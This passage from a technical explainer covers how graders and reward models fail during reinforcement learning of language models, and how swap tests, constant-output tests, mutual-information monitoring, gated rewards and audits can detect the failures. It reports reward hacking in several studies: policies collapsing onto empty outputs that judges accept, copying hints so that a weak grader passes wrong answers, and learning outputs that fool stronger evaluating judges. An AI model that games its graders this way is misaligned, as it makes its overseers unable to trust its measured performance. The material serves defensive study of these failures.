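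Removing the input is a weaker test than swapping it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried both on reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Removing the question changed the scores less than replacing it with a different question or altering its numbers. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% without any selection. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, which may be why the question added so little. Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each score change, so their results do not show how often a wrong question lowered the score.

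A grader can also depend on the input in unwanted ways. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical replies under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The reward model gave higher scores under the white and male versions. Scoring under the white version instead of the black version raised the reward by 0.331 for replies written for the white version and by 0.153 for replies written for the black version. The difference of 0.178 is a value of D, so it does not cancel, and it rewards the policy for tailoring replies to the attribute. A team should therefore also test the grader by swapping details that ought not to affect the score.

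### The constant-output test

To measure the gap in pass rates, the team scores one fixed output on every input and compares its pass rate with that of the policy's own outputs. This distinguishes graders that the swap test cannot, such as the Lean compiler and the check for boxed answers. Neither uses the task input, but before training, few of the policy's outputs passed the compiler, while most passed the box check.

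The swap test can also catch a grader that receives the input but ignores it. But a test that used only ordinary answers could have missed the judge that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to most questions.

A fixed list of empty phrases will not find every weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a search of judges' own likely outputs that found tokens with acceptance rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound, and more realistic additions had acceptance rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. In training against one such judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that took hold within about 170 steps. The team should therefore add whatever its own policy repeats most often to the list and rerun the test during training. Fuzzing can cover wrong outputs that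 are not empty.

### Whether outputs still reveal their inputs

During training, the team can apply a kind of swap test to the policy itself. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, did this with models trained as agents on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and web shopping. They estimated the *mutual information* between input and reasoning, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, their simplest estimate works as follows:

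1. The policy writes several pieces of reasoning for each input, as it does in training anyway.
2. For each piece, the system calculates the probability that the policy would write exactly that text for each of the 64 inputs.
3. The system picks the input with the highest probability.
4. The score is the share of pieces for which this is the true input.

If the reasoning contains no information about the input, the system picks the true input by chance one time in 64 (1.56%). The main experiments used batches of eight inputs, where chance is 12.5%.

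A continuous version compares the probability of reasoning z under its own input xᵢ with its average probability over all P inputs:

(1/|z|) · [log p(z|xᵢ) − log((1/P) Σⱼ p(z|xⱼ))],

where |z| is the number of tokens. The result is close to zero when the reasoning would suit any input equally well. It cannot exceed log P divided by |z|, or about 0.04 for 100 tokens and 64 inputs, so it can rise simply because the reasoning gets shorter.

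Engineers more often monitor entropy, which splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X),

where I(X; Z) is the mutual information and H(Z|X) is the variety among pieces of reasoning for the same input. Entropy monitors usually track only H(Z|X). It can stay high while I(X; Z) falls, so the reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the input. Wang and colleagues call this *template collapse*.

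In some runs, agents based on Qwen2.5-3B produced reasoning that revealed little about the input. The retrieval score fell early, before task success declined, while entropy rose. Across runs, the best form of the measure had only a moderate rank correlation with task success, 0.39, and entropy had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. Checking the format did not detect the problem, because some of the affected runs kept nearly perfect formatting.

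The loss was sometimes partial. In one comparison on the box-pushing puzzle, the reasoning could be matched to its input 54% of the time at the best step of the run without the team's repair, compared with 84% in a run with it. If those batches had the usual eight inputs, 54% is far above the 12.5% expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute this collapse to a weak reward signal. When all attempts at an input earn similar rewards, the reward gives the policy little direction. The KL penalty and entropy bonus still act with the same strength on every input, and they push the reasoning towards text that would suit any input. A blind grader did not cause the collapse, since the puzzle's reward depends on whether the boxes reach their targets.

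To test this, the team trained four models, each on a different quarter of the inputs, sorted by how much the rewards varied. From the quarter with the most varied rewards to the quarter with the least, the mutual-information measure was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, and task success was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. A falling measure is therefore a sign that outputs are losing their connection to the input, but it doesn't show why. If the grader did well on both tests before training, a weak signal is the more likely cause.

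The repair in RAGEN-2 trains only on the inputs whose rewards vary most. With PPO, it raised average peak success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But if the grader cannot see the input, this filter could make training reinforce empty outputs. A group with one "False := sorry" among 15 failed translations has varied rewards, so the filter could keep that group.

The measure also misses outputs that copy something from the input, such as the reply "config" or the list of eastbound trains. It would miss a model that reasons correctly but gives the same final answer every time, because Wang and colleagues apply it only to the reasoning. A team should measure final answers separately and have someone read a sample.

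### Requiring a content check before other rewards count

If a grader cannot see the task input and empty outputs pass more often than real attempts, the team can add a check on content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a *gate* for instruction following, which rewards a reply only if a program confirms that it meets the constraint and a judge confirms that it genuinely addresses the request. The developers added the judge because training with the program alone led the model to circumvent the task. FormaRL also used a gate as its reward, and training with it produced acceptable translations, whereas training with either check alone produced none.

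Adding the two scores can still favour empty outputs. In this hypothetical example, empty outputs always meet the constraint, faithful ones meet it 10% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of faithful outputs, whether or not they meet the constraint. The table gives average rewards, with 1 point for each check passed.

| Reward | Faithful output | Empty output, judge never accepts it | Empty output, judge accepts it 10% of the time |
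|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Sum with content counted double | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Gate: both must pass | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With a plain sum, an empty output scores 1 for form alone, which is more than a faithful output scores on average from both checks. Doubling the weight on content fixes this. In general, that weight must exceed (1 − p)/(a − e), where p is the share of faithful outputs that meet the constraint, and a and e are the shares of faithful and empty outputs that the judge accepts. Here the threshold is 1.125 with the perfect judge and about 1.29 with the other judge. LIFT's average of form and content is also a sum, so how well it protects against empty outputs depends on how many of the requirements concern content.

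A gate needs no such weight, but it can fail if the judge is poor. Faithful outputs pass both checks only 8% of the time in this example, so if the judge accepts 10% of empty outputs, empty outputs become the better choice. The team should run the constant-output test on the judge too and compare the result with how often faithful outputs pass both checks.

Gates also make rewards rarer. At a success rate of 8%, about a quarter of groups of 16 contain no rewarded output and so provide no training signal. If faithful outputs met the constraint only 2% of the time, more than three quarters of groups would contain no rewarded output. CALIF, the likelihood bonus from Yoon and colleagues, avoids this problem but keeps some of the incentive to produce empty outputs.

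### Correcting training with audits

Even a gate can accept wrong outputs, and the training logs alone cannot show how many. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical training runs with the same grader. In one, every accepted output is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training makes the same updates and the logs are identical. A monitor that uses only the logs therefore cannot tell the runs apart, and a correction based only on the logs cannot guarantee fewer wrong outputs without losing correct ones.

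Knowledge of the task can overcome this limit. For example, the retrieval measure uses only the logs, but it is useful because engineers also know that good answers to different questions should usually differ.

An *audit* adds information by checking whether an accepted output is really correct. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, auditing 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training:

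1. The grader scores the outputs, and the system audits each accepted one with probability ρ.
2. Each audited output that proves wrong counts 1/ρ times, to represent the wrong ones that nobody checked.
3. From these, the system estimates h, the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of accepted errors.
4. The system makes the ordinary update and also moves the parameters against h.

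Moving against h can suppress correct outputs too, because the same parameters produce both. *Projected audit correction* therefore first removes the part of h that lies along g, the direction that most increases acceptance:

v = h − (g·h/‖g‖²) g.

If g is (1, 0) and h is (0.6, 0.8), then v is (0, 0.8). Moving against v does not change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so any probability the correction takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones.

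The proof assumes that the grader accepts every correct output and that training follows the exact gradient. It also assumes that the audits cover every error that the policy produces and the grader accepts, and that the correction outweighs the reward's push towards errors. Partial coverage can be enough if the update that corrects the audited errors also reduces the others.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the grader checked only the last pair of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so an answer copied from the hint passed. The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

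| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, moving against h | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, moving against h | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With a quarter of accepted outputs audited, the projected correction needed an average of 72 audits per run. The projection raised accuracy sooner but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

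Audits caught this fault, but the swap test and the retrieval measure would probably have missed it, because the hint changes from prompt to prompt and copied answers therefore still depend on the input. The task was favourable for auditing, since a program supplied perfect labels and accepted errors were common from the start. Errors that are rarer overall may still be easy to find, because audits cover only accepted outputs. In the worked example with two classes of output, empty outputs start as 1% of all outputs but 20% of those that pass, so auditing 72 accepted outputs would find about 14 empty ones.

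Occasionally switching to a trusted grader seems to work less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. Using a trusted grader every tenth step led to delays instead of stalls, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the word that the faulty grader rewarded.

### What a sighted grader costs

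Checking content takes time. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, adding a model-based check to a rule-based one raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. In another, a small model that rechecked only the answers rejected by the rules added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. With a gate, a team can first run the program, which needs little compute, and send the judge only the outputs that pass. The judge then has more to check as the policy improves, because more outputs pass.

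Judges also make errors that are riskier in training. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. One analysis found that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

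Finally, the policy may learn to exploit the judge. In the experiments where five of ten runs collapsed, retraining the judge on known empty outputs prevented the collapses, but a new search still found tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. In other experiments, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. A team that adds a judge therefore still needs audits by people or by a program that can determine the right answer.
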